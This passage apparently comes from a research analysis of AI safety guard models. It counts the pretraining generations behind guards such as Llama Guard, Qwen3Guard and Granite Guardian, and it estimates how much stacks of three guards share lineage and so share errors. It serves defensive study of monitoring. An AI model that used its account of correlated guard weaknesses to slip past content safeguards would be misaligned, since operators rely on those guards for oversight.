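Counting families overstates how much guard models share when a developer pretrained its newer models from random weights. The alternative is to count generations, which are groups of models, in one or more sizes, that a developer pretrained without starting from its earlier models. Developers don't always publish enough information to tell where one generation ends and the next begins.

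| Family | Candidate generations | Likely number | Widest plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2, 3, 3.1 and 4 | 3 or 4 | 3 to 4 |
| Qwen | 2.5, 3 and 3.5 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Gemma | 2, 3 and 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral | 7B (two versions), NeMo and Small 3 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Granite | 3 and 4.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Kanana | First version and 1.5 | 1 or 2 | 1 to 2 |
| gpt-oss | One release | 1 | 1 |
| InternLM | 2 | 1 | 1 |
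| Total | | 17 to 19 | 15 to 20 |

The likely range depends on whether Meta made Llama 3.1 8B by further training Llama 3 8B, and whether Kakao made Kanana 1.5 the same way. The wider range allows for less likely cases, such as Mistral having made Small 3 from NeMo.

Guards are spread unevenly over these generations too. Seven of the 39 descend from Llama 3.1, five from Qwen3 and four from Qwen2.5, while many generations have only one guard. The effective number of generations is between 10.5 and 11.8, well below the actual number.

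Llama 3.1 leads by even more if each model size counts as a separate pretraining run, because all seven of its guards derive from the 8B model. No single size of Qwen3 has more than four guards in the table. Llama 3.1 8B therefore seems to be the most widely shared pretraining run, although Qwen has overtaken Llama among new guards.

### Have guards become more varied since 2024?

Dividing the 39 rows by year gives ten guards from 2023 and 2024 and 29 from 2025 and 2026.

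| Family | 2023–2024 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen | 0 | 11 |
| Gemma | 1 | 4 |
| Mistral | 2 | 2 |
| Granite | 1 | 2 |
| Kanana | 0 | 2 |
| gpt-oss | 0 | 1 |
| InternLM | 1 | 0 |
| Effective number | 3.1 | 4.2 |

Llama's share fell from half to about a quarter, while Qwen's rose from zero (excluding ShieldLM) to 38%. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, made four of the eleven Qwen-based guards.

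The rise in the effective number is weaker evidence, partly because a sample of ten is likely to include fewer rare families than a sample of 29. A fairer comparison is the chance that two different guards from the same period share a family, which fell only from 24% to 21%. CoPE-A's date is also uncertain. It counts as 2025, the year of its paper, but Zentropi wrote in October 2026 that it had released the original CoPE "almost two years ago", which could mean late 2024. Moving it to the earlier period would change the effective numbers to 3.5 and 4.1.

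TRACE shows the opposite trend. The effective number of families is 2.3 for its seven models from 2023 and 2024, and 1.8 for its eleven from 2025 and 2026. Eight of those eleven are built on Qwen, and six of those eight are from Alibaba. The effective number also falls when names are counted instead of models, from 3.0 to 2.3. Neither sample is random. TRACE is small and omits Granite Guardian, while the larger table includes many research guards that few operators may use. Both samples show a shift from Llama to Qwen, but they don't establish whether guards as a whole have become more or less varied.

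### Could downloads show which lineages matter most?

Weighting each guard by its use would be better than counting a research prototype the same as a widely deployed product. But there are no comparable dated download figures for the main guards, so a weighted count would mostly reflect which figures were available.

The two available download counts suggest that the weights would be very uneven. Qwen's card for Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B showed 1.33 million downloads in a month in mid-2026. The card for CoPE-B-A4B, which Zentropi last updated in May 2026, showed 582. For these two guards alone, the effective number would be barely above one.

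Downloads also measure use poorly. An automated test that fetches a guard every night adds about 30 downloads a month, while a company that downloads it once and checks a billion messages adds one. Customers of a hosted service may download nothing. The *BELLS-O* tests, for instance, accessed Llama Guard 4 through the hosting company Together AI. Zentropi, which offers the CoPE models through its own service as well as for download, says some of the world's largest websites use CoPE in production. Even accurate traffic figures wouldn't show which guards operators run together, which is what matters for shared mistakes.

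### Three stacks of three guards

An operator who runs three guards on the same traffic could choose any of these combinations:

| Stack | Names | Publishers | Families | Pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, Nemotron Safety Guard v3, Roblox Guard 1.0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| WildGuard, AprielGuard, Shieldstral | 3 | 3 | 1 | Probably 3, at least 2 |
| Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard 8B, Granite Guardian 4.1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

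All three guards in the Llama Guard 3 stack start from Llama 3.1 8B or its Instruct version, although their names and publishers make the stack look varied. Adding SIREN as a fourth guard might not add an independent lineage. SIREN detects harm from the internal signals of the model it protects, and *PGuard* lists that model as Llama 3.1 8B.

The three guards built on Mistral models come from Ai2, ServiceNow and Mistral. They are probably much less uniform than the guards built on Llama 3.1, though a count by family makes the two groups look equally uniform. The main uncertainty is whether the base models of AprielGuard and Shieldstral come from the same pretraining run.

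The stack of guards built on Llama 4, Qwen3 and Granite 4.1 covers three model families with no known shared weights. Replacing Granite Guardian with Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B would keep the count at three, since NVIDIA's guard is built on Gemma 3, but the new guard would be linked to Qwen3Guard through training data. According to Zhu and colleagues, NVIDIA fine-tuned its guard on reasoning from Qwen3-32B, the model that also corrected labels for Qwen3Guard.

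Nobody has published the error correlations for these stacks, but the judge models that Hossain and colleagues tested allow a rough estimate of the benefit of using different bases. Under their formula and measured correlations, three judges on different bases would be equivalent to about 2.0 independent judges, and three on the same base to about 1.7. If guards behave similarly, using three lineages instead of one would help, but by much less than a factor of three.
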